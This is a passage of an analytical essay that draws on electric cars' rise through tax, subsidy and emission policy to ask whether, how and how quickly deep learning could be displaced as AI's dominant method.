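Norway taxed cars heavily and had no large carmakers to protect, so its government could make electric cars competitive simply by not taxing them. It has exempted them from the 25% value added tax since 2001, and buyers also avoid most of the registration tax. The Norwegian EV Association's *Norwegian EV policy* lists other benefits, including access to bus lanes from 2005, half-price company car tax from 2009 to 2017, and a right to charging for people in apartment buildings from 2017.

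By 2025 the tax exemption covered the first 500,000 kroner of a car's price, so it was worth up to 125,000 kroner, or about $12,000. The cost to taxpayers grew as the policy succeeded. The OECD's *Norway's evolving incentives for zero-emission vehicles* put the lost revenue at 11.3 billion kroner, and newmobility.news' later *Norway to tighten VAT gap* (2025) put it at 17.5 billion.

The total is much larger if it includes other car taxes. The Norwegian Government's *Norway is electric* estimates that the state collected 640 billion kroner less from 2007 to 2025 than it would have at 2007 tax levels. But it adds that electric cars caused only part of this loss, so dividing the total by the number of electric cars would exaggerate the loss per car.

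In 2025 about 97% of new cars in Norway were electric, nearly all of them battery electric. This shows that almost everyone buying a new car in a cold, mountainous country will choose an electric one if it is cheap enough and there are enough chargers. But conditions in Norway are unusually favourable, because buyers are rich, hydropower is plentiful and many houses have parking. Its market is also too small to have affected battery prices much.

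The government is now withdrawing its support. It cut the tax-free amount to 300,000 kroner in 2026 and will end the exemption in 2028, according to the IEA. It has also proposed higher registration taxes on gasoline cars, so electric cars may keep part of their price advantage after the exemption ends.

### China's cities, subsidies and suppliers

China started with city fleets. In 2009 the government launched the Ten Cities, Thousand Vehicles programme, which aimed to put a thousand electric vehicles on the road in each of ten cities. It later extended the programme to 25 cities. Most of the vehicles were buses, taxis and other public vehicles. Like the American delivery trucks of 1910, city buses could manage with limited batteries because they returned to a depot. By the end of 2017 Shenzhen had replaced its entire fleet of about 16,000 buses with electric ones.

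Big cities then gave private buyers a reason to switch, at little cost to the state. To control traffic, Shanghai limited the number of licence plates for gasoline cars and auctioned them, often for around 90,000 yuan (about $13,000), while plates for electric cars were free. The national government also subsidized electric car purchases until the end of 2022 and exempted the cars from a 10% purchase tax.

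The Chinese government supported suppliers as well as buyers. The IEA's *What Next for the Global Car Industry* (2025) credits low-cost loans and other industrial policies with helping companies build large factories, supply chains and better batteries. For several years in the 2010s, carmakers could in practice get the full subsidies only if they used batteries from approved Chinese companies. BYD and CATL were two of the main beneficiaries. BYD began by making phone batteries, and CATL grew out of a company that made them.

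Until 2018, China and the United States had produced similar quantities of electric car batteries at similar prices. By 2024 China had produced over six times as many, and its packs were more than 20% cheaper, the IEA reports. Sixfold production is about 2.6 doublings. If prices fell 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and each country learned only from its own factories, Chinese packs would have been about 44% cheaper. The actual gap was about half that, which suggests that American buyers also benefited from what other countries had learned, for example through imported cells and equipment. A country that subsidises a new technology therefore pays for some of the progress that foreigners use.

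Competition in China has hurt companies and early buyers. The country's electric car factories can make about twice as many cars as they do, which has pushed down profits. New models have also improved so fast that old ones lose value quickly. At the end of 2025, a three-year-old electric car in China was worth 42% of its original price, compared with just over 50% in the used car market as a whole. About 80% of used car dealers refuse battery electric cars more than five years old, according to an estimate the IEA cites.

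### Europe's carbon dioxide limits

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each carmaker sells, and counts battery electric cars as emitting zero. A carmaker that exceeds its limit pays a fine of €95 per car sold for every gram per kilometre over it.

A carmaker whose gasoline cars emit 120 grams per kilometre can meet a limit of 94 if about 22% of its sales are battery electric, since 78% of 120 is about 94. If it is above the limit, each electric car sold in place of a gasoline one cuts its fine by 120 × €95 = €11,400, so it would accept up to that much less profit on the electric car. Its shareholders or the buyers of its gasoline cars have to make up the difference, and the government spends almost nothing.

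The limits tighten in steps, and electric car sales tend to rise when they do. European sales stagnated in 2024. In 2025 the limit fell to 15% below its 2021 level, carmakers brought out cheaper models such as the Renault 5, and sales rose by more than 30%. The IEA attributes the rise mainly to the new limit. Falling battery prices also helped, and some countries brought back purchase subsidies.

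Carmakers also won concessions. In 2025 the EU let them meet the new limit as an average over three years. The existing law requires all new cars sold from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring only a 90% cut in emissions, with carmakers offsetting the rest through measures such as low-carbon steel and renewable fuels. The proposal had not become law by May 2026, when the IEA calculated that electric cars would exceed 90% of European sales in 2035 even if it did. California's 1996 cuts to its mandate were much more damaging, because carmakers had hardly begun to sell electric cars and could still drop them.

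### A quarter of sales, a twentieth of cars

Carmakers sold more than 20 million electric cars in 2025, or 25% of all new cars. Battery electric cars made up 65% of the electric cars sold, so about 16% of all new cars had no engine.

| | Share of new cars that were electric, 2025 | Share of all cars in use that were electric |
|---|---|---|
| World | 25% | about 5% |
| China | almost 55% | about 13% |
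| Europe | 28% | about 5% |
| Norway | about 97% | more than a third |

In the United States, electric cars made up just under 10% of sales. The Chinese figures include some "zero-mileage" cars, which dealers register as sold and immediately resell as used, often to meet targets or collect subsidies. The IEA cites estimates that these were about 4% of China's electric car sales, too few to change the overall trend.

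Electric cars' share of all cars on the road rises much more slowly than their share of new sales. There are about 1.5 billion cars in the world, and people buy about 80 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 19 years. The next table assumes that the total number of cars stays the same, that electric cars start at 5% of the total, and that every car scrapped before 2036 runs on gasoline.

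| Electric share of new sales | Electric share of all cars at the end of 2035 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 25% | 18% |
| Rises steadily to 50% in 2035 | 26% |
| Jumps to 100% in 2026 | 58% |

The middle row is close to the IEA's expectation that, without new policies, electric cars will make up about half of sales in 2035. The table slightly overstates electric cars' share because it doesn't account for those that owners will scrap. Even if every new car sold from January 2026 were electric, most cars on the road would have only an engine until 2034. Filling stations and mechanics will therefore have business for many years after carmakers switch to electric cars.

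By 2024, sales of conventional cars had fallen 30% from their 2017 peak. Electric cars cannot have caused the first part of this decline. Their sales grew more than 14-fold between those years, so only about 1.2 million were sold in 2017, between 1 and 2% of the market. The car market first weakened for other reasons and then collapsed in the pandemic. When buyers came back, many chose electric cars and hybrids. In 2019, there was little reason to think from sales of conventional cars that they had peaked for good.

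### What happens when governments withdraw support

Governments spent about $60 billion supporting electric car purchases in 2025, mostly by giving up tax revenue. This was about $3,000 per car, or just under 7% of what people and governments together spent on electric cars, down from over 12% in 2019. The $60 billion excludes costs that emission limits impose on carmakers. Several countries have recently cut their support, which gives some idea of how much sales depend on it.

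| Country | What the government did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Ended its discount for clean cars | Electric car sales fell by 70% in 2024, then stabilised |
| Germany | Ended purchase subsidies in 2023 | Share of sales was 31% in 2022 and about 30% in 2025 |
| Canada | Ended rebates of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in early 2025 | Sales fell by more than 30% in 2025 |
| Türkiye | Raised its lowest tax rate on battery electric cars from 10% to 25% in July 2025 | Sales dipped, then returned to their June level by December |
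| United States | Ended tax credits of up to $7,500 after September 2025 | Fourth-quarter sales were 45% below those of a year earlier |
| China | Halved its purchase tax exemption in January 2026 | Sales fell at first, but electric cars exceeded 60% of the market in April |

American sales fell partly because many people had bought early to get the tax credit. Sales in the first nine months of 2025 were almost 15% higher than a year before, and sales for the whole year were only slightly lower than in 2024. But American sales were weak again in the first quarter of 2026, so some people had also decided against an electric car, at least for the time being. The end of penalties for missing fuel-economy standards also gave carmakers less reason to cut prices or promote electric models.

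German electric car sales took two years to recover after subsidies ended. They rose by half in 2025, when the EU's CO2 limit for new cars had tightened, cheaper models were available, and company cars still had tax advantages. A country can therefore end one kind of support without a lasting drop in sales if other policies remain and prices keep falling.

China provides the best evidence that electric cars can sell without subsidies. Nearly 70% of its battery electric cars cost less than conventional ones in 2025 before government incentives, up from around 50% in 2021. Battery electric sport utility vehicles matched gasoline ones in average price for the first time, and medium-sized electric cars were under 15% more expensive. In Europe, battery electric cars still cost about 20% more on average, and in the United States electric sport utility vehicles cost nearly 25% more.

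The Chinese figures for 2026 are harder to interpret because total car sales fell by more than 20% in the first half of the year, so electric cars gained share in a shrinking market. Even so, electric cars did much better in China than in the United States. Chinese buyers lost half of a tax break, yet electric cars made up a larger share of their purchases than before.

War in the Middle East disrupted oil supplies in 2026 and started an oil crisis. Global electric car sales in the first quarter were 8% lower than a year earlier, mainly because of declines in China and the United States. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) reports that sales rose by 35% from the first quarter to the second. Electric car sales for the first half of the year were slightly below those in the same period of 2025 and made up 24% of all car sales. The IEA now expects that share to be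 29% for the full year.

Electric car sales in Australia, Brazil, India, Korea and Vietnam from March to June were roughly double those in the same months of 2025, according to the IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026). In Australia, gasoline prices rose by 34%, and electric car sales in April were nearly three times as high as a year earlier, Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports. After the oil embargo of 1973, drivers who wanted an electric car could get little besides the CitiCar, which had a range of 40 miles. In 2026 they could choose from more than 600 battery electric models, with an average range of about 235 miles. Some of the extra demand may disappear if oil becomes cheap again, as it did in the 1980s.

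How much policy matters thus depends mostly on the price of electric cars in each country. Under current policies, the IEA expects emission and fuel-economy standards to drive most sales growth outside China, while in China and a few other emerging markets low prices will be enough to increase sales. In some other countries it expects sales to stall. If every government withdrew its support, electric cars would probably keep most of the Chinese market but lose a good part of their share in Europe and the United States until prices fell further.

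### What survived the change

Most of what the car industry had built was still useful for electric cars. They use the same roads, and carmakers can usually convert a factory to make them within a year without stopping production of gasoline cars. In 2010, Tesla bought a California plant where General Motors and Toyota had made gasoline cars together, and it later built the Model S there.

Parts suppliers also kept most of their market. Carmakers spend $1.3 trillion on parts each year, and over two-thirds of that goes on seats, brakes, lights and other parts that don't power the car or drive its wheels. Only around 20%, or about $260 billion, goes on parts specific to engines. Parts specific to electric cars account for another 10%, nearly seven times their share in 2019.

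Companies and regions that specialised in engines have the most to lose. European factories make over 90% of the engines and engine parts in European gasoline cars, but just over 40% of the batteries and related parts in European electric ones. The IEA estimates that the battery makes up about a quarter of an electric car's value. Chinese companies control at least 85% of the world's capacity to make battery components. The Shanghai area has 26 battery factories, while Detroit and Nagoya, the home regions of the American and Japanese car industries, have one each.

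### Established carmakers and newcomers

Established carmakers have lost more ground in electric cars than in the market as a whole. Companies that mainly make cars with engines still account for about 98% of conventional car sales but only around 55% of electric ones, according to the IEA. With electric cars at 24% of the market, these companies sell about 88% of all cars. If all cars sold were electric and these companies kept their 55% share, they would lose more than a third of their present share of the whole market. The 55% includes Chinese companies such as Geely that sell both kinds, so it overstates how well Western and Japanese carmakers are doing.

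Companies that make only electric cars raised their share of electric car sales from 35% in 2019 to 45% in 2024. Chinese carmakers of all kinds supplied 60% of the world's electric cars in 2025, while European and North American carmakers supplied about 15% each. Tesla supplied more than half of the North American carmakers' total.

Established carmakers' strength abroad has not protected them either. Japanese companies supply two-thirds of all cars sold in Southeast Asia, where their dealers and mechanics should have given them an advantage. Yet Chinese brands sold more than half of the region's electric cars in 2025, and the Vietnamese company VinFast sold about a third. Japanese carmakers had focused on hybrids and had few cheap electric cars to offer.

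Starting early did not guarantee success. Tesla did more than any other company to make electric cars desirable, but its sales fell by almost 9% in 2025, to 1.64 million. BYD overtook it that year with sales of almost 2.26 million battery electric cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop* (2026). Nissan, which sold an affordable electric car years before most of its competitors, is giving up a factory in Mexico, and the IEA names BYD and Geely among the bidders for it.

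## How far deep learning's position resembles the gasoline car's

Engine plants, fuel pumps and mechanics' skills protected the gasoline car from electric rivals, but roads and suburbs did not, because they suited any car. Deep learning has similar protection only if some of what has been built around it would be useless to a successor.

Klinger and colleagues use the combustion engine as a warning for AI. In their account, a powerful but flawed technology gains momentum, people explore fewer alternatives, and they later regret the choice when its drawbacks become fully clear. The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* compares choosing between an engine and an electric motor to choosing between AI that follows logical rules and AI that learns from data. The chapter relies on Klinger and colleagues' measurements, so it does not add independent evidence.

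### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues collected all 1.84 million papers posted on the preprint site arXiv up to August 2020 and identified about 100,000 on AI. They used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, to sort the papers' abstracts into 557 usable topics.

They measured diversity in three ways. *Balance* is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics. The *Weitzman* measure adds up how different the topics are from one another, whatever their size. The *Rao-Stirling* measure combines the two. It multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Two completely different topics of equal size score 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. If one of them grows to 90% of papers, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09, while the Weitzman measure stays the same.

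Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic model and an equal number of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, and some measures declined in the last years.

Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers on all three measures. The difference is less clear for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues ran 18 regressions that compared companies with other organisations, adjusting for how much each published. The gap was more than twice its standard error, a common threshold for statistical significance, in only five of them. Some of the organisations with the narrowest range of topics were leading universities, such as MIT and Stanford.

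These results describe the field in 2020, and they are weaker evidence about deep learning's dominance than they seem. Diversity rose between 2012 and 2017, just as deep learning was taking over. A topic model treats medical scans and driverless cars as different topics even if researchers use the same kind of network for both. Similarly, a count of trucks, taxis and racing cars in 1930 would have shown a lot of diversity, though nearly all of them had gasoline engines.

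Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026) found a different pattern over the same years in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*. They sorted about 494,000 papers from AI conferences and journals, published between 1990 and 2021, into 150 topics. The topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. They suggest this may be due to deep learning. The two studies probably disagree because Klinger and colleagues used preprints. Ninety-four percent of their AI papers date from after 2012, when researchers from more and more subfields were starting to post preprints. Conferences and journals had published work from those subfields all along.

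More recent measurements also disagree. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became steadily more alike, though slightly more slowly after 2021, while mathematics and physics papers hardly changed. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to computer scientists gathering around deep learning and generative AI. But they measured computer science as a whole, so its papers could have become more alike because more of them are about AI, even if AI research itself is as varied as before.

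*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no narrowing within AI. It analysed 13,388 papers that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had voted for between May 2023 and April 2026. The entropy of the topics, a measure of their variety, stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. That number is too high because a language model generated the topic labels and often gave one subject several names. The five largest topics covered 56% of the papers. Four were kinds of deep learning model, and the fifth, reinforcement learning, was a way of training them.

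AI researchers seem to apply one method to a wide variety of problems. The OECD points out that this concentration may be efficient, because it keeps researchers out of dead ends. But it also leaves fewer people who might discover that an approach considered a dead end can work.

Older methods have survived outside the leading machine learning conferences. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compared these conferences with about 580,000 other machine learning papers. After deep learning took off, the conferences moved towards it, while the other papers drifted further from them. Electric motors survived in a similar way, in forklifts and milk floats, but those niches did not produce the battery that cars needed. An older method's survival is therefore weak evidence that it will improve enough to return.

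### Chips and the hardware lottery

The closest counterpart to the filling station is the computer chip. An ordinary processor carries out complicated instructions well one after another, but it must fetch its data from memory through a narrow channel. A graphics chip does the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. Each layer of a neural network mostly multiplies a large table of weights by a list of inputs, which graphics chips do well.

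*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

An idea that needs other kinds of calculation gains much less. Suppose a graphics chip multiplies matrices (tables of numbers) 50 times as fast as an ordinary processor and does everything else at the same speed. If matrix multiplication takes up a share m of a program's running time on the ordinary processor, the graphics chip makes the whole program faster by a factor of

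1 / ((1 − m) + m/50)

A program with m = 99% runs about 34 times as fast, and one with m = 50% only about twice as fast. If the two were equally fast on ordinary processors, the first now runs about 17 times as fast as the second, although neither method has itself improved.

Capsule networks were proposed as an alternative to the networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, which were good at detecting parts of an object but poor at representing how the parts fit together, or at recognising the object when it was rotated. A capsule is a small group of units that represents a part along with properties such as its position and angle. Capsules for parts pass their output to a capsule for a whole object if their predictions about that object agree, as when an eye and a mouth both predict a face in the same place.

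This repeated checking for agreement does not fit well into large matrix multiplications. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard, who found that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. Researchers could therefore test them only on a small scale, while other networks were improving by getting larger. Capsule networks may also have had other faults, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

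The transformer was lucky enough to suit graphics chips. The recurrent networks it replaced in language processing read a text one word at a time, which left most of a graphics chip idle, while a transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. Amir Yazdanbakhsh of Google DeepMind worries that chips built for transformers could hold back rivals such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it word by word. In *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), he notes that text diffusion has no efficient hardware yet.

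Deep learning got its chips much as gasoline cars got their fuel. Video game players had already paid for graphics chips, as lamp owners had paid for the kerosene trade. Specialised chips followed once deep learning had won. Google's first AI chips did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt on neural networks as other processors did, according to Yazdanbakhsh. Chipmakers now put AI first even when this harms scientific computing, so an AI method that needed the same hardware as weather simulations might have to rely on hardware that was getting worse.

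Someone could build a chip for a new method, but it would be a risky investment. Hooker estimated in 2020 that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The cost is probably several times higher today on the newest manufacturing processes. The chip also has to stay useful for more than three years to pay for itself, while AI methods can change within months. Chip designers therefore prefer to build for methods that already have customers, and a new method cannot easily get customers without a chip.

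Carmakers and charging companies faced a similar deadlock in the early 2010s, but the one in AI is easier to break. An electric carmaker had to cover whole countries with chargers, while Google could build a chip for a new method without persuading anyone else, because it designs its own chips, trains its own models and sells access to them.

Hardware also doesn't explain every rival idea's failure. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) discusses two ways to make artificial neural networks more like the brain. One is to use *spiking networks*, whose units send brief pulses only when their input changes. These have been known since the 1990s, but standard chips run them poorly, and they save energy only on special hardware. The other is to let each unit transform its inputs separately before adding them up. This would often take a single line of code, yet few researchers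 do it. Many alternatives probably remain rare because nobody has shown that they work better.

### Software, people and other industries

Software libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow are deep learning's equivalent of a mechanic's tools. A researcher can easily try a new kind of network by describing it in a few lines of code, and the library works out the backpropagation. But someone whose method does not use backpropagation gets little help from these libraries and may have to write much of the software from scratch.

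Symbolic AI, which relies on logical rules, led the field before deep learning and had similar advantages. Until the mid-1990s most AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, programming languages suited to such rules. Companies and governments built computers to run these languages, as Japan did in its fifth-generation project of the 1980s. Neural network researchers had no convenient language until the 1990s and often worked in C++. Tools and training did not keep symbolic AI in the lead for long, although far less money depended on it than now depends on deep learning.

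The supply of skilled people has grown enormously. The number of papers at five leading AI conferences rose from 2,445 in 2017 to about 19,800 in 2025, according to Khanbayov and Kurban's *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). The same people can also work on more problems. Fishman and Hancox-Li note that language researchers once needed training in computational linguistics, which image specialists lacked. Now both use transformers, so an improvement in one field quickly spreads to the other.

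These researchers can change topics quickly. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year at the five conferences mentioned language models in their keywords. In 2025, 3,720 did, nearly a fifth of the total. But researchers who moved to language models kept their chips, their libraries and most of their skills, so we can infer little from this speed about how fast they could leave deep learning.

AI companies also have a financial reason to stay with deep learning. Suppose exploring a different method costs $100 million and has a 2% chance of finding something worth $20 billion. The average return is $400 million, so society should want somebody to try. But if rivals would copy a success and leave the discoverer with only a tenth of its value, the company can expect just $40 million and will not try. Klinger and colleagues cite an economic model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers neglect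 alternatives for a similar reason. AI companies that keep their methods secret may retain more than a tenth of the value, which would make exploration more attractive.

Other industries reinforce deep learning, as oil companies and road builders reinforced the gasoline car. The companies that led AI research in 2020 already had large amounts of data and computing power from search engines, online advertising and social media. Deep learning needed both, which gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. These companies would have less reason to welcome a method that worked well on a small computer with little data.

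Deep learning also keeps improving, and like the gasoline car, it has been combined with its rivals' features. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined trained networks with tree search, a traditional method of looking ahead through possible moves. The electric starter similarly gave gasoline cars one of the electric car's main attractions, starting without a hand crank.

People have also underestimated how much deep learning could still improve. Hooker argued in 2020 that making networks bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains. One image recognition network had nearly twice as many weights as its predecessor but was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate, at 80%. She compared pursuing human-like intelligence through size to building a ladder to the moon. Models have since improved greatly, partly through size and partly through better training methods.

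The table separates what a successor could use from what it could not.

| | Useful to almost any kind of AI | Useful mainly to deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply, cooling and networks | Chips designed for large matrix multiplications |
| Software | Cloud services and general programming tools | Backpropagation libraries and code tuned for transformers |
| People | Programmers, chip designers and data centre engineers | Experience of designing and training networks |
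| Data | Text, images and tests | Datasets so large that another method might not need them |
| Products | Customers, chat windows and programming interfaces | Prompts and workarounds that suit today's models |
| Trained models | Their answers, which a successor could learn from | Their weights |

The assets in the right-hand column are worth a great deal of money, but much of that value is lost quickly as they wear out or become obsolete. A gasoline engine plant could operate for decades, while companies replace a leading model within a year or so and then have little use for its weights.

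### Why a switch could be faster than in cars

Chips don't last as long as cars. Companies usually write off AI servers over five or six years, while replacing all the world's cars would take about 19 years. AI companies therefore have frequent chances to buy different hardware. If a new method ran on existing chips, they could adopt it without waiting for those chips to wear out.

Whether a successor to deep learning could run on existing chips depends on how it works. Many kinds of calculation use matrix multiplication, and data centres could run a successor that relied on it as well as they run transformers. The investment in chips would then help the successor, just as paved roads helped electric cars. But the chips would make it harder to switch to a very different method, such as spiking networks, which would benefit little from them and have to compete with methods that benefited more.

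Users would hardly notice if some products switched from deep learning to another method. A driver who buys an electric car has to find somewhere to charge it, but someone who types a question into a chatbot does not need to know how the answer is produced. The company that runs the chatbot could change the method overnight if the new one gave answers that were at least as good.

Business customers have more to lose from switching. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how companies that use AI to write software adapt their tests, workflows and stored knowledge to a particular model or platform, which makes moving to another supplier expensive. But this mainly ties customers to a supplier, which can still change its method. It also gives an established supplier time to adopt a rival's method before its customers leave. Gasoline carmakers often failed to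 adopt electric cars in time.

Finally, a few companies train the most capable models, so switching to a new method would require the agreement of only a few groups of managers and engineers. They could test it privately while continuing to sell their existing models. The switch to electric cars required millions of buyers to each risk a large sum on an unfamiliar product. Having fewer decision-makers makes a switch faster once a better method exists. It may also make such a method harder to find, because a handful of companies with similar views will try fewer things than hundreds of independent ones. Around 1900, hundreds of small carmakers tested gasoline, steam and electric cars at their own expense.

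The scale of investment works against a switch away from deep learning. In 2026 large technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, largely for AI. That is at least comparable to the roughly $260 billion the world's carmakers spend each year on parts specific to engines.

Money already spent on a method makes it cheaper to continue, though it doesn't force a company to do so. Suppose that chips account for 60% of the cost of running a model over the chips' lifetime, and electricity and upkeep account for the other 40%. A company that owns the chips will keep using them unless a rival method that needs new hardware can do the same work for less than 40% of the old total. Once the chips wear out, the rival only has to cost less than the old total. This protection would fade within about five years if companies stopped buying chips, but they renew it with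 every new data centre.

The same investment also pays for the search for a successor. AI companies employ thousands of researchers, and testing an unusual idea on a moderate scale takes only a small part of their computing power. Gasoline carmakers' engine plants were much less useful for testing batteries. The investment probably protects deep learning well against methods that need different chips, but hardly at all against methods that can use the same ones.

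### Neural networks had already lost once

Deep learning resembles the electric car as well as the gasoline car, because neural networks also lost and came back. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine with a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron could not compute certain properties of an image unless it had a unit connected to every part of it. More layers would also have solved the problem, but they thought such networks would take too much computation to train. Most researchers worked on symbolic AI instead.

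Neural networks first recovered in the 1980s, when backpropagation made it practical to train several layers. By Zhou and colleagues' count, the multilayer perceptron was the largest topic in AI research in the early 1990s. Neural networks then declined again. Ordinary processors of the time could train only small ones. Some engineers built special chips for neural networks, but too few customers bought them to pay for improved versions. Makers of nickel-metal hydride batteries for electric cars had the same problem a few years later.

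Neural networks recovered a second time when researchers began training them on graphics chips in the 2000s and the internet supplied many images and texts for training. In 2012 a network trained on two graphics chips won a well-known image recognition contest by a wide margin.

Deep learning's history closely resembles the electric car's in some ways. Both ideas were sound but lacked a complementary technology, which was graphics processors for deep learning and lithium-ion batteries for the electric car. Consumers paid for the development of those processors by buying hardware for video games, and of those batteries by buying camcorders, phones and laptops. Both technologies also had an earlier revival that failed, and in both fields a few specialists kept the knowledge alive.

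But neural networks returned much more easily. Symbolic AI had no equivalent of a billion cars and a worldwide network of filling stations, so there was little to displace. Fishman and Hancox-Li date deep learning's takeover of image and language research to around 2015, three years after the contest. Electric cars took 17 years to get from Tesla's Roadster to a quarter of sales, with a great deal of government help. Deep learning also did things that older methods could barely do, such as identifying what was in an ordinary photograph, while electric cars mostly did the same job as gasoline cars.

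A future challenger to deep learning would therefore have a harder task than neural networks did in 2012, because the incumbent would be larger and richer. Its task would still be easier than that of the electric car, which had to replace millions of privately owned cars and a network of roadside pumps. In a 2017 interview quoted by Klinger and colleagues, Joshua Tenenbaum, an AI researcher at MIT, was encouraged by the history of backpropagation. He hoped that his own work might have a similar late success, though it could take another couple of decades.

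Most technologies that lose never come back. Steam cars did not, and neither did the LISP computers of the 1980s. The history of neural networks shows that a forgotten method can win when a complement improves, but it can't be used to predict which forgotten method will.

### What would count as a replacement

People who ask when deep learning will be replaced may mean different things. The table compares four kinds of change in AI with similar changes in cars.

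| What changes | In cars | In AI | What a successor could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component or training method | Carburettor to fuel injection | Training on human ratings to training on answers that a program can check | Nearly everything |
| The architecture | One type of engine to another, such as gasoline to diesel | Recurrent networks to transformers | Chips, libraries, data and most skills |
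| How networks learn | No close equivalent | Backpropagation to learning rules that work locally, as in the brain | Data, some skills and perhaps the chips |
| The principle | Engine to electric motor | Trained networks to something else | Buildings, power, data and customers |

Changes in the first row are common. Du and colleagues report that about a quarter of papers on reinforcement learning in mid-2024 mentioned training on human feedback. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, a newer method that scores several of a model's answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. Image generators also switched from an older type of network to transformers.

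A new architecture is like a new type of engine. A driver who switches from gasoline to diesel uses a different pump at the same filling station and can probably keep the same mechanic. Likewise, when transformers replaced recurrent networks, researchers kept their graphics chips, software libraries and backpropagation.

Replacing trained networks altogether is comparable to changing the power source. The successor would need to get its abilities some other way, for example from explicit rules or from programs it wrote and tested itself. Most of what is listed in the right-hand column of the earlier table would lose its value. Networks with local learning rules are a borderline case. They would still have layers and weights but would not be trained by backpropagation, which nearly all of today's deep learning uses.

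Systems that combine methods are harder to classify. A hybrid car still depends on its gasoline engine, and AlphaGo depended on its trained networks even though it also used tree search. It seems reasonable to count a combined system as deep learning if it would lose most of its abilities without the network. If the network had only a minor function, like the electric starter in a gasoline car, deep learning would be a component of another kind of system.

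How long deep learning is likely to last depends greatly on whether one means a single architecture or the approach as a whole. Convolutional networks, the type that won the 2012 contest, led image recognition for less than a decade, and recurrent networks led language processing for an even shorter time. Transformers have led language processing since about 2018, which is already long by comparison. A sensible estimate of how long an architecture will lead is therefore some years, perhaps a decade or two.

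A principle's dominance is measured in decades. Symbolic AI was the mainstream approach for about 25 years, from the 1960s to the mid-1980s, and the gasoline engine lasted about 115 years. Deep learning has been dominant for little more than ten. Symbolic AI is the closer precedent in subject, but it never had the customers or investment that deep learning has. The gasoline car had both, but its buyers and infrastructure changed far more slowly than AI companies do. Deep learning's dominance as a principle could therefore plausibly last longer than symbolic AI's but be much shorter than the gasoline engine's.

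## What the case suggests about when deep learning could be replaced

Electric cars won back part of the market after five things had happened, and each would leave an observable sign if it happened in AI. Some resemble Cowan and Hulten's routes out of lock-in. The table's conditions for niches and new technology are stricter than theirs, because both existed by 2003 and had not been enough to bring electric cars back.

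| Condition | How electric cars met it | Sign to look for in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A missing complement matures elsewhere | Electronics firms improved the lithium-ion battery | A chip or program that a rival method needs gets better because customers outside AI pay for it |
| A niche pays for the rival | Chinese bus fleets and sports car buyers bought early models | Customers buy a rival method for a quality that most AI users will want later |
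| The leader has a fault that its own improvement cannot remove | Every gasoline engine emits carbon dioxide | A weakness persists while models improve at everything else |
| Someone with power cares about the fault | Governments in China, Europe and California favoured cars without exhaust | A law or a very large customer demands something deep learning cannot provide |
| The rival can reuse much of the existing stock | Electric cars use the same roads and most of the same parts | Companies train and run the rival on chips they already own |

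### Which conditions AI meets so far

Symbolic AI has the best example of a complement maturing elsewhere. A *solver* is a program that takes a problem written as logical constraints and either finds an answer guaranteed to satisfy them or proves that none exists. Engineers use solvers to check computer hardware and software, according to AAAI (2025), a report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These customers pay for better solvers for reasons largely unrelated to chatbots, as laptop buyers once paid for better batteries. A system that combined trained networks with logic could use the solvers immediately. Brain-like chips still lack a mass market like this.

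Engineers who buy solvers for their guaranteed correctness are also a niche market. This niche looks more promising than forklifts were for the electric car. AAAI considers guarantees particularly important for AI agents that act on their own, so buyers in the main market may come to want them too.

It is much less clear that deep learning has a fault like the gasoline engine's carbon dioxide emissions. Knock once limited gasoline engines, but engineers largely overcame it. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the faults the AAAI panel found in current systems. They plan poorly over long periods, cannot keep learning and have no structured memory of past events.

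Models have recently improved at long tasks, so long-term planning looks more like engine knock, a problem that was solved without replacing the gasoline engine. Continual learning is harder to classify. Companies usually freeze a model's weights before release, partly because training on new material can damage what the network learned earlier. But the definition of deep learning doesn't rule out further training, and a better procedure might solve the problem.

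Unreliable answers may be more like carbon dioxide, which a gasoline engine can't avoid producing. More training makes a network's errors rarer, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is right. A company can add a checker to the network, as carmakers added catalytic converters to cars. This works well for mathematical proofs, which a machine can check line by line, but badly for legal advice.

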